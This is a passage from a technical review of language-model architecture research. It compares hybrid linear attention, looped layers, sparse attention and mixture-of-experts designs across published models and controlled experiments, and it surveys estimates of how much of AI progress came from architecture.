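*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a hybrid that had three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each latent attention layer with a model that used latent attention in every layer. Moonshot AI trained mixture-of-experts models of five sizes, from 0.65 to 1.7 billion active parameters, and fitted a curve to the results for each design. The overall gain was reported as a factor of about 1.16.

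The fitted curves set *E* to zero and have slightly different exponents, 0.0536 for ordinary attention and 0.0527 for the hybrid. The formula above then gives a gain of 1.19 · *C*^(−0.017), with *C* in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The gain falls from 1.18 for the smallest model to 1.14 for the largest, and would disappear at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the training compute of a model like DeepSeek V3. But the difference between the exponents could easily be noise, since it is only 0.0009 and each exponent was fitted to five models.

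The comparison may also understate the gain, because the team searched carefully for the best training settings for the ordinary model and then used the same settings for the hybrid. The team also trained much larger versions of both on 1.4 trillion tokens, each with about 20 times the compute of the largest model in the curves. These versions had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and the hybrid still did better on most benchmarks.

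A comparison by Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used more than ten times as much compute again. They started with Olmo 3, a model with 6.8 billion parameters and sliding windows in three layers out of four, and replaced the sliding-window layers with gated delta-rule layers. They trained the resulting model, Olmo Hybrid, on about 6 trillion tokens. It reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. The match isn't exact, because the hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and the team changed a few training settings. Unlike the Kimi comparison, this one also doesn't show that the new layers beat full attention, because they replaced sliding windows.

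The 35% saving corresponds to a gain of 1.5, but this is not directly comparable with Kimi's 1.16. Olmo 3 trained on far more text than is efficient for a model of its size, so additional text barely lowers its loss. According to the curve the institute fitted to its ordinary transformers, a 7-billion-parameter model at that point would need almost twice as many tokens to lower its loss by 0.02. A developer who could also choose a better model size would need only about 40% more compute for the same reduction. The same improvement in loss therefore looks much larger when measured as a saving in tokens at a fixed model size.

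The institute also trained smaller models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, each on five amounts of data. With the same fixed exponents for both designs, the data-dependent term of the loss curve was 12% smaller for the hybrid, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The curves also predicted the loss of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%. The overall comparison is less certain. At 10²² operations, the projected loss is 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 lower for the hybrid to 0.06 higher.

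The institute's explanation for why a hybrid would learn faster builds on the proofs in the previous section. The institute treats language as a large collection of small tasks, some of which an ordinary transformer can't solve exactly. The transformer has to approximate those with something like a lookup table, which takes more examples. A more powerful design, such as a hybrid, learns them sooner and can use what it saves on other tasks.

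One of the institute's tests counts against this. The institute trained some hybrids with the standard delta rule, in which *β* can't exceed 1, and others with the extended rule, which can follow the cups. At 1 billion parameters, the standard version scored 0.667 bits per byte on the institute's benchmarks and the extended version 0.669 (lower is better). So the extension that was decisive in the cup puzzle made no visible difference to language modeling. The standard rule may have some other theoretical advantage over transformers, but nobody has proved one.

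Loss can also fail to show the main weakness of these designs, which is poor recall from long texts. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) finds that the share of full-attention layers mostly affects this recall and has little effect on loss. Moonshot also found little effect on loss with one, three or seven linear layers for each full-attention layer, as perplexity on held-out text stayed between 5.65 and 5.70. With fifteen, it rose to 5.82, worse than the 5.77 of a model with only full attention.

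### What extra experts, tables and streams are worth

Sparse experts have produced much larger gains. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Ant Group's Ling team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The gain over dense models grew predictably as the share of active experts fell and as training compute rose. To test the formula it derived from these results, the team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The two models performed about equally well, although the mixture-of-experts model used less than a seventh of the compute.

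To achieve that gain, the mixture of experts has to store many parameters that it doesn't use for a given token. Qiu and colleagues tried to rule out extra parameters as the cause of their result. They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 400 billion tokens, some with other additions in place of the gate.

| Version | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
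| Original | none | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| More key-value heads | 50 million | 5.979 | 59.8 |
| More query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5 |
| Four more experts per layer | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.8 |
| Gate with a value for each output number | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| Gate with one value per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1 |

The smaller gate lowers perplexity more than twice as much as adding 400 million parameters of experts, so it does something other than add capacity. The benefit is smaller in a 28-layer dense model, where the gate lowered the loss by 0.013 after 400 billion tokens and by 0.008 after 3.5 trillion. The batch size and learning rate also differed between those two runs, so longer training may not be the only reason the benefit shrank.

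Yan's group also tested wider versions of the parallel residual streams that DeepSeek introduced as mHC. 张 reports that a sixteen-stream design in which each layer updates only four streams reached a given loss with 33% less compute than an ordinary transformer and 16% less than four-stream mHC. This implies that four-stream mHC uses about 20% less compute than an ordinary transformer.

A method that reduces the cost of training can increase the cost of using the model. JTok-M slowed inference by about 7%. If the cost of inference rose by the same 7%, total costs would rise for a company that spent more than five times as much on inference as on training, despite a 35% saving on training.

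### Looping with the budget held fixed

Experiments with dense models suggest that looping a block is less effective than adding distinct blocks at equal compute. *SMELT* cites work by Schwethelm and colleagues, who found that running a block *r* times is roughly equivalent to having *r*^0.46 distinct blocks. Two passes are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 blocks but use the compute of two.

Mixtures of experts offer a way around this because they can gain parameters without using more compute per token. SMELT runs the middle half of the layers twice, so one of its models, which has 12 layers, runs 18 in total. To offset the extra compute, the designers shortened the token's vector from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. This also made each expert smaller, so they increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. They adjusted the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size. The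 looped model has 0.4% more parameters than the ordinary one and uses 2.9% more compute per token, a difference the fitted curves account for.

The team trained looped and ordinary models in four sizes, up to 1.6 billion active parameters and 54 billion in total, on about 215 billion tokens. Looping saved 6.8% to 10.0% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and 14.7% to 18.0% at 10²¹, depending on the share of active experts. Ordinary models therefore needed 1.07 to 1.22 times as much compute to match the looped ones. The scaling exponent was 0.250 for looped models and 0.237 for ordinary ones, so the advantage grows with scale within the range tested. Extending the curves to 10²² operations gives a saving of about 20% for the sparsest models, with a 95% interval of 0% to 51%.

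In a small version, two passes gave the lowest loss, 1.926, compared with 1.945 without looping, 1.939 with three passes and 1.936 with four. Each extra pass uses compute that would otherwise go to longer vectors. *LoopTitan* (2026) repeats the comparison with 0.2 billion active parameters, but its looped model has 88 experts per layer instead of SMELT's 96, to make the budgets match. *LoopTitan* also notes that SMELT doesn't state the size of its experts, so a repetition has to fill in some details.

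Mixture-of-Recursions, which lets each token take a different number of passes, has a less consistent record. In the equal-compute results Raschka describes, the ordinary transformer was best at 135 million parameters. At larger sizes, Mixture-of-Recursions caught up and often did better. Its lead was clearest at low training budgets, and at the highest budget several of the results were nearly equal. Because some tokens skip passes, it also trained on more text for the same compute, so part of any gain comes from additional data.

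### Which abilities improved

A single loss figure averages over very different kinds of text, so the table compares each of the two large hybrids with an ordinary model on benchmarks. The ordinary model's score comes first in each cell. Olmo's scores are from the end of pretraining, except those in the last row, which were measured after further training on long texts.

| Ability | Kimi Linear, 48 billion parameters | Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion parameters |
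|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 47.2 → 51.0 | 31.2 → 35.7 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 71.6 → 72.9 | 48.6 → 52.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH for Kimi, an average of several tests for Olmo) | 54.7 → 54.7 | 23.3 → 27.0 |
| Programming (EvalPlus for Kimi, an average for Olmo) | 59.5 → 60.2 | 19.6 → 17.1 |
| Long texts (RULER, 128,000 tokens for Kimi and 64,000 for Olmo) | 81.3 → 84.3 | 70.9 → 76.9 |

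Both hybrids did better on knowledge and long texts, while results for mathematics and programming were mixed. The improvement on long texts is surprising, because the limits of a fixed-size memory should matter most there. The remaining attention layers probably handle exact recall. Merrill and colleagues report a larger improvement for Olmo, of 14 points to 85.0, but that version also removed the model's usual encoding of token positions. With the same method of extending the context as in Olmo 3, the gain was only six points.

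Better pretraining didn't always lead to better reasoning. After the institute applied part of Olmo 3's later training to the hybrid, the hybrid still led Olmo 3 on knowledge but fell behind in difficult mathematics. After the last stage, it scored 10.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 20.4 for Olmo 3. The developers had designed that training for Olmo 3, so it may not have suited the hybrid. After ordinary instruction training, Kimi Linear scored slightly higher than its baseline on the same test, 21.3 to 20.6.

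Looping produced a different pattern of gains. In *SMELT*, looping saved 20.4% of the compute on code at 10²¹ operations, compared with 14.9% on text about factual knowledge and 14.8% on web pages. The gain was about 50% larger on documents longer than 256 tokens than on shorter ones. The looped models also made better use of examples in the prompt. Their average lead over ordinary models was 0.9 percentage points without examples and 1.9 points with one or more.

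The researchers then tested whether looping improved benchmark scores more than its lower loss would predict. The largest looped models scored 1.9 points higher than predicted on symbolic problems, but only 0.1 higher on world knowledge. Saunshi and colleagues had found something similar in dense models, where looped models had a worse loss at equal compute but did disproportionately well on reasoning tasks.

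The earlier finding that looping helps with multi-step mathematics but not with storing facts comes from *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study of "virtual logic depth". Raschka notes that adding distinct parameters did increase how much a model could memorize in the study's tests. SMELT's modest gains on knowledge fit this pattern, since its looped and ordinary models have about the same number of parameters.

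Allen-Zhu went further toward isolating single skills in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) by training small models on artificial data, with separate tasks for reasoning depth, reasoning breadth, storing facts, manipulating facts and following nested grammar. Architectures differ widely on these tasks, whereas ordinary pretraining at a typical academic scale, about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, often gives differences too small to distinguish from chance. His main finding was that adding a simple layer that blends each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it roughly doubled the depth of reasoning a model could learn. The layer also raised simple linear attention to about the level of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet.

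Such tasks don't measure how much a skill matters in real text. Kimi Linear has a similar component, a short convolution that mixes neighboring tokens in its linear layers. Removing it raised perplexity only from 5.65 to 5.70, a difference of 0.009 in loss. The two results don't conflict, because Kimi Linear is a different model with other ways of passing information between neighbors. But a design that doubles performance on an artificial task may reduce loss on ordinary text by only half a percent.

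### How much to trust the gains

The table converts the measured savings to one unit.

| Change | Compared with | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts (Ling team) | Dense model | More than 7 |
| Learned vectors for each token (JTok-M) | Mixture of experts | 1.5 |
| Sixteen residual streams | Ordinary residual connection | 1.5 |
| Hybrid (Olmo Hybrid) | Attention with mostly sliding windows | 1.5, in tokens at a fixed size |
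| Hybrid (Kimi Linear) | Latent attention in every layer | 1.16 |
| Looping the middle layers (SMELT) | Ordinary mixture of experts | 1.07 to 1.22 |

Multiplying these figures would be a mistake because the changes may partly overlap in their effects. Transformers often waste attention on the first token of a text, a pattern called the attention sink. Qiu and colleagues found that their gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The second pass in SMELT also shifts attention away from the start of the text, so a looped model might benefit less from the gate. Olmo's tests of a gate on the linear layers also suggest overlap. Removing the gate made purely linear models worse at every size, but in hybrids its removal made little difference and sometimes helped.

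Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because SMELT trained each configuration only once. In its tests of which layers to loop, at the highest share of active experts, the loss was 1.937 when 8 of the 12 layers ran twice, 1.941 with 10 and 1.932 with all 12. There is no obvious reason for the loss to rise and then fall, and the fall of 0.009 is about half of the 0.019 by which looping reduced the loss in the best configuration. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of looping. On one measure, the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, the looped model did better in all 96 comparisons. These came from only 16 pairs of training runs, but the looped model would still be very unlikely to do better in all 16 if looping had no effect.

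Selection probably inflates some of the gains. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 versions and highlighted the best, which probably scored well partly by chance. Researchers also publish successes more readily than failures, so nobody knows how many designs laboratories have tried and dropped. *Linear Attention Architectures* is unusual in reporting that its original idea, which passed memory errors from one layer to the next, did not improve on matched models. A modified version helped, but its advantage shrank when the model was larger or trained for longer. According to 张, Yan said that many new designs learn faster at first, but their loss curves merge with the old design's as training continues, and that this had happened to his own group.

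Results can also reverse as models get larger. In the Olmo experiments, hybrids with Mamba-2 layers beat the transformer at every size from 60 to 760 million parameters, then lost at 1 billion, with 0.698 bits per byte to the transformer's 0.682. These sizes are nominal. The institute gave each design the same number of layers and the same vector length, so some hybrids had more parameters than their nominal size. The 760-million-parameter hybrid with gated delta-rule layers, for example, had about 940 million. The institute therefore relied more on the fitted curves, which use exact parameter counts, than on these direct comparisons.

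All these experiments are small compared with frontier training. SMELT's largest run used 2.2 × 10²¹ operations and Olmo Hybrid's about 2.6 × 10²³, while outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵. When scaling curves are extended that far, small differences in the exponent can change which design comes out ahead. SMELT's curves imply that looping becomes more valuable with scale, and Kimi Linear's imply that its hybrid design loses its advantage before GPT-4's level of compute. Neither experiment has enough data to support such a projection, and *SMELT* says that predicting results at 10²⁵ operations would require training runs of that size.

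## Successive open models that changed one part

The largest controlled comparison in the previous section used about a hundredth of the compute that outsiders estimate was used for GPT-4. Successive releases of open models come closer to real use. Their designs are public, companies run them for paying customers, and a developer that updates a model often keeps most of its layers and data. But developers rarely change only one thing, and they choose most of the tests they publish.

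### Sparse attention in a finished DeepSeek model

DeepSeek came closest to a controlled comparison in September 2025 with V3.2-Exp. The only architectural change from its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, is a learned selection of 2,048 earlier tokens for each token to attend to. DeepSeek deliberately matched the two models' training settings and gave both the same kind of post-training. Two months later, V3.2 kept the architecture of V3.2-Exp and added more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data and with a weaker penalty for long answers.

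| Test | V3.1-Terminus (full attention) | V3.2-Exp (sparse attention) | V3.2 (more reinforcement learning) | V3.2-Speciale (longer reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | not given |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 80.7 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 21.7 | 19.8 | 25.1 | 30.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 74.9 | 74.1 | 83.3 | 88.7 |
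| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 88.4 | 89.3 | 93.1 | 96.0 |

Adding sparse attention changed these scores by between −1.9 and +0.9 points. Further training of the same architecture then raised four of the five by 2.5 to 9.2 points. The test settings may have differed slightly between releases, which could affect the comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, V3.2 scored 23.9 with the official prompt and 25.1 with DeepSeek's own. Even so, further training clearly affected the scores more than sparse attention did.

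Outside tests also showed little or no loss. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between anonymous answers, the two September models had similar ratings in November 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its predecessor on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, and did consistently better on Fiction.liveBench, which uses long stories.

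Those gains may not be due to sparse attention. To adapt the model, DeepSeek trained it on another 944 billion tokens in sequences of 128,000, about 6% as much text as in V3's original pretraining. This extra training could have improved the model's handling of long texts or offset some harm from the selection. The comparison still shows that a developer can convert a very large model to sparse attention and keep about the same abilities. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released V3.2-Exp.

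*Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (November 2026) is much less favorable to sparse attention. It notes that open models had been catching up with closed ones for years, then fell about six months behind around the time their developers adopted sparse attention. It also gives theoretical limits on what sparse-attention models can compute.

The timing is weak evidence. DeepSeek described a widening gap in December 2025, when it was only starting to use sparse attention and most other open models still used full attention. It attributed the gap to this reliance on full attention, too little compute for post-training, and poor performance on agent tasks. The matched pair is also evidence against sparse attention having caused a large loss, at least on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

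### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax adopted linear attention earlier than most. Its M1 model, from June 2025, had 456 billion parameters, 46 billion of them active. One layer in eight used full attention, and the rest used lightning attention, an early form of linear attention. MiniMax reported that M1 needed 25% of DeepSeek R1's computation to generate 100,000 tokens. Four months later the company released M2, which used full attention in every layer.

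The scores don't show the effect of the reversal, because M2 was also a much smaller model with new training. MiniMax's explanation of its decision is more informative. M2 had 230 billion parameters, of which 10 billion were active. M1 had solved 56.0% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek's comparison table lists M2 at 69.4%. On AIME 2025, M1 scored 76.9% and M2 scored 78.3%.

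The company's engineers wrote that their small hybrids matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, such as MMLU and MATH. Larger hybrids, however, were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which one retrieved fact determines what to look for next. The engineers devised tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But they didn't know whether those tests would predict performance at a still larger scale, or what other weaknesses they had missed.

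MiniMax also had practical objections to linear layers. Even in training, they needed careful software to use chips efficiently, and their fixed-size memory was sensitive to low-precision arithmetic. Services save a lot of computation by storing the processing of a prompt and reusing it when the prompt is repeated, but support for this with linear layers was immature. MiniMax could therefore expect a smaller saving in practice than the theoretical reduction in operations.

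This conflicts with *Kimi Linear*, in which the hybrid beat full attention on most benchmarks, including those for long texts. Design differences may explain part of the conflict. M1's lightning attention fades old content at a fixed rate and has no delta rule to replace outdated values, and M1 had about half Kimi Linear's share of full-attention layers. But MiniMax's experience fits one result from Olmo Hybrid, which led its ordinary counterpart after pretraining but did worse at competition mathematics after reasoning training. A hybrid can do well on loss and short tests and still have a weakness that appears only in long chains of reasoning.

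MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) appeared in June, and the company's October model uses sparse attention throughout. Unlike linear attention, this design keeps an entry for every earlier token, which may help with multi-hop questions.

### Qwen's hybrid, with several other changes

Alibaba moved the other way. Its Qwen3 models used full attention in every layer, while Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, used Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four. Qwen3-Next had 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active.

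Alibaba reported that pretraining Qwen3-Next took 9.3% as much compute as pretraining Qwen3-32B, a dense model that it matched or beat on most tests. Hybrid attention explains little of this reduction. Qwen3-Next used about a tenth as many parameters per token and trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. Those two differences alone would reduce compute to about 4%, by the usual estimate of 6 × active parameters × tokens. The reported figure was higher, probably because sparse models use chips less efficiently.

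Qwen3-30B-A3B is a better comparison because, like Qwen3-Next, it has about 3 billion active parameters. Qwen3-Next performed better and took less than 80% of the chip-hours to train. But it has more than twice as many total parameters, and Alibaba increased the number of experts per layer from 128 to 512, added a gate to the attention layers and trained the model to predict several tokens at once. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

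The clearest benefit was speed. Alibaba reported more than ten times the throughput of Qwen3-32B on texts longer than 32,000 tokens, though sparse experts again account for some of the difference. Alibaba then kept the three-to-one layout in Qwen3.5, which suggests its engineers either did not run into MiniMax's problem or found it acceptable. Qwen3.5 also changed in size and training, so it can't be used to measure the effect of the layout.

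### GLM-5.4 and a second pass through 28 layers

Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that the first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once. Each token therefore passes through 106 layers instead of 78, which takes roughly 36% more computation with the same 750 billion parameters.

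Zhipu did not train the looped model from scratch. It started with the finished GLM-5 base model and converted it through further training, which required three changes:

- The numbers in each token's vector grew from one pass to the next, so the later layers received inputs unlike those in their original training. Zhipu added a gate that controls how much of each update the model keeps. After training, the first pass made cautious changes and the second made its full update. On harder tokens, the first pass changed more.
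- To avoid doubling the cache, the second pass reads the entries selected in the first and stores only a window of 128 tokens of its own.
- The second pass also reuses the first pass's choice of which earlier tokens to consult. Zhipu found that choosing again made almost no difference.

Zhipu's experience conflicts with that of the Nanbeige developers in two ways. Looping from the start worked better than conversion in Nanbeige's much smaller model, whereas Zhipu argues that looped models trained from scratch tend to fall behind ordinary ones on the same budget. Sharing a cache between passes also made Nanbeige's model worse. Zhipu's extra window may have prevented this in its own model, or sharing may do less harm in a large model with sparse attention.

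Zhipu's only published controlled comparison used a 30-billion-parameter model with the same kind of architecture. The looped and ordinary versions had the same number of parameters, but the looped one used about 10% more total training compute.

| Test | Ordinary | Looped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 19.17 | 30.42 | +11.25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 47.58 | 56.26 | +8.68 |
| AA-LCR, reasoning over long documents | 40.33 | 47.67 | +7.34 |
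| MMLU-Pro | 71.65 | 75.05 | +3.40 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 50.20 | 53.47 | +3.27 |

These differences are large, and scores improved on all five tests, though the AIME score is noisy because that test has only 30 problems. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, 10% more compute would lower the loss by only about half a percent, so extra compute alone seems unlikely to explain the result. However, a little more training on well-chosen reasoning problems can raise scores by much more than its effect on loss would suggest.

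The pattern agrees with *SMELT*, which found that looping helped more with reasoning than with knowledge. The size of the gains differs, since *SMELT* measured a reduction in training compute of at most 18%. However, *SMELT* narrowed its looped models to keep compute per token about equal, while Zhipu kept the network the same size and let the looped version use more compute on every token, both in training and in use. Zhipu's result therefore shows that extra depth helps a given network, but not that looping is the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

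The looped version also wrote 2% to 15% fewer tokens, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. Zhipu interprets this as reasoning that has moved from text into the second pass. Maier finds that plausible but notes that other effects of the additional training could also explain the drop. If the small model repeats the same share of its layers as the large one, each answer still takes about 16% to 33% more computation despite being shorter.

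There is much less evidence about GLM-5.4 itself. Zhipu claims it is comparable in intelligence to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but published no benchmark scores with the announcement. A chart in its documentation shows GLM-5.4 winning 51.1% of comparisons with GLM-5.3, losing 23.1% and tying the rest, but does not describe the tasks or judges or give the number of comparisons.

Even a reliable lead over GLM-5.3 would not show that looping was responsible, because Zhipu's scores rose between its previous two releases without a change in architecture. GLM-5.3 has exactly the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on the firm's index of nine benchmarks. GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 60 on a slightly revised version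 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*.

Early users had mixed results. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, asked the model for his usual drawing of a pelican on a bicycle and found it similar in quality to GLM-5.3's, though one drawing is a weak test of reasoning. Maier cites a TechRepublic report on early third-party coding tests in which GLM-5.4, at its highest effort setting, took about four times as long as a competitor. Zhipu acknowledges that the model is prone to "marathon thinking", long stretches of reflection and self-correction, so the 30-billion-parameter model's shorter answers may not carry over to difficult tasks.

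Better evidence of what the second pass contributes may come soon, because outsiders could measure it using the model's weights. By 3 December, *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the model as having open weights, with seven companies offering it. Zhipu charges the same price per token as for GLM-5.3. It plans to increase both model size and loop depth, according to Sina's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026).

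### Advertised length and usable length

Developers advertise the maximum text length a model can accept, but the model may answer less accurately on texts far shorter than that. RULER tests for this with artificial tasks, such as finding planted facts and tracing chains of variables. It counts a length as usable if the model scores above 85.6%, the score of the older Llama 2 7B on texts of 4,000 tokens.

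Alibaba published RULER scores for Qwen3-Next and two full-attention models. All three were built for contexts of about 262,000 tokens, which can be extended to about a million.

| Text length in tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B (full attention, 3 billion active) | Qwen3-Next (hybrid, 3 billion active) | Qwen3-235B-A22B (full attention, 22 billion active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| 128,000 | 89.1 | 96.0 | 93.9 |
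| 256,000 | 82.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| 512,000 | 78.4 | 86.9 | 90.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 72.8 | 80.3 | 84.5 |

By RULER's standard, Qwen3-Next can use 512,000 tokens, about half the advertised maximum. The smaller full-attention model already misses that standard at 256,000, so keeping exact entries in every layer does not guarantee good recall. As in the controlled experiments, the hybrid does better on long texts than a full-attention model with similar compute per token. The larger full-attention model overtakes the hybrid beyond 256,000 tokens. The hybrid's fixed-size memories may be filling up, but the larger model also has about seven times as many active parameters.

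RULER mostly tests retrieval, which is easier than reasoning about the retrieved text. AA-LCR is closer to real work, with 100 questions that require combining information from sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens. Zhipu's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* page advertises a "solid" context of a million tokens for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis measured the model's AA-LCR score at 71%, nine points above GLM-5.1's, so it got 29% of the answers wrong at about a tenth of its advertised length. A model that accepts a million tokens may therefore not reason reliably over them. The score doesn't give a usable length, though, because some of the errors are probably failures of reasoning that would also occur with shorter documents.

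### What cheaper long outputs make possible

Efficient attention barely changed DeepSeek's scores directly, but it may have raised them indirectly by making longer reasoning practical. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes full attention as an obstacle to effective post-training, because reinforcement learning requires generating huge numbers of long attempts.

The saving depends on the length of each attempt. In each of V3's 61 layers, 128 attention heads compare the current token with 576 stored numbers for every earlier token and average 512 of them. Across all layers, this takes about 17 million operations per earlier token. With sparse attention, the model does this for only 2,048 tokens, and the indexer performs about 1 million 8-bit operations, which take less compute, on each earlier token. The table gives the totals for one chain of thought with a short prompt, in units of 10¹⁵ operations.

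| Tokens written | Parameters | Full attention | Sparse attention, with indexer | Total with full attention | Total with sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 7.4 | 85 | 8.5 | 92 | 16 |

V3.2 generates about 16,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem. At that length, sparse attention saves a little under half of the operations. At 100,000 tokens, it saves more than four-fifths, so the same number of operations would be enough for nearly six times as many attempts. Costs would probably fall by less, because chips also spend time moving data.

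Developers have been using more of these long outputs. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training V3.2 as on pretraining it, and reports that scores rose steadily as it increased the reinforcement-learning budget. On Codeforces programming problems, V3.2 averaged 42,000 tokens and reached a rating of 2,386, while V3.2-Speciale averaged 77,000 tokens and reached 2,701. On Artificial Analysis' index, average output per task grew from 26,000 tokens for GLM-5.1 to 43,000 for GLM-5.2.

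Agents need long contexts even more, because they accumulate search results and tool outputs as they work. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, more than 20% of the tasks exceeded V3.2's limit of 128,000 tokens. The model scored 51.4 when it had to stop at the limit and 67.6 when software trimmed or restarted its context so it could continue. Attention that takes less computation makes a higher limit practical, although software achieved much of the same effect here.

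MiniMax trained M1 to reason in three weeks on 512 chips, which cost about $535,000 to rent, and credited lightning attention with making this efficient. It then trained M2 for agent tasks with full attention and kept costs down by using far fewer active parameters. DeepSeek R1 had also learned to reason with full attention, so reasoning models don't require efficient attention. No developer has published a comparison of what the same reinforcement-learning budget achieves with each kind of attention.

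## Estimates of how much past progress came from architecture

Pairs of open models show what happened when one developer changed one design. To estimate architecture's contribution over a decade, researchers compare hundreds of models or rebuild and retrain old designs. They first work out how much of the improvement came from more compute, and usually call the rest algorithmic progress, although it includes better data and training as well as new architectures. Separating these factors is harder, and estimates of architecture's share of algorithmic progress differ widely.

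### Fitting curves to published models

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all on Wikipedia articles or an old collection of newspaper text, and fitted a curve that predicts loss from a model's parameters *N*, its training tokens *D* and its release date:

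*L* = *A* / (*N* · e^(*gY*))^*α* + *B* / (*D* · e^(*hY*))^*β*

*Y* is the number of years since a reference date. In the curve, a later model counts as having more parameters and more data than it really has, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which this excess grows.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. At the central rate, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold, so it accounts for nearly 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000 figure comes from extending the yearly rate over the whole period, and no two models in the data differ in efficiency by anything close to that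 much.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement from one specific model to another came from scaling, and put the share at 60% to 95%. Scaling explained 59% of the progress from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM (long short-term memory network, the leading design before the transformer), and 93% of the progress from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

The study estimated that the transformer itself was equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. This is about a fifth of the algorithmic gain, or nearly two years of progress. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimates that the better balance between model size and data that researchers adopted in 2022 was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress. The study's curve assumes that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, so it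 could not have detected an advantage that grows with scale.

The yearly rate may be far too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the companies with the most data also tend to have the best methods, so a fitted curve can confuse the effects of the two. He roughly estimates that this bias makes progress look nine times too fast on a log scale. If so, the true gain would be about 12% a year rather than 2.8-fold. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

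Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a four- to five-fold gain a year from two generations of Meta's Llama models. Ho's best guess is now ten-fold a year, including later training, but his 80% range is 2- to 50-fold.

Later work supports the large role of scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, measuring performance by scores on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test instead of loss. Improvements common to all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Among the best models, however, scale accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

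That share may be too high. It is based on an almost 5,000-fold rise in compute from Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of the data, to GPT-4.5, the best at the end. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula. GPT-4.5 would therefore have needed about 4 × 10²⁷, some 200 times the outside estimates for GPT-4. If compute rose less than this, other causes would account for more of the improvement.

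### Rebuilding the old designs

Curves fitted to published models can't show which innovations mattered. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Older version | Compute-equivalent gain |
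|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each step | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
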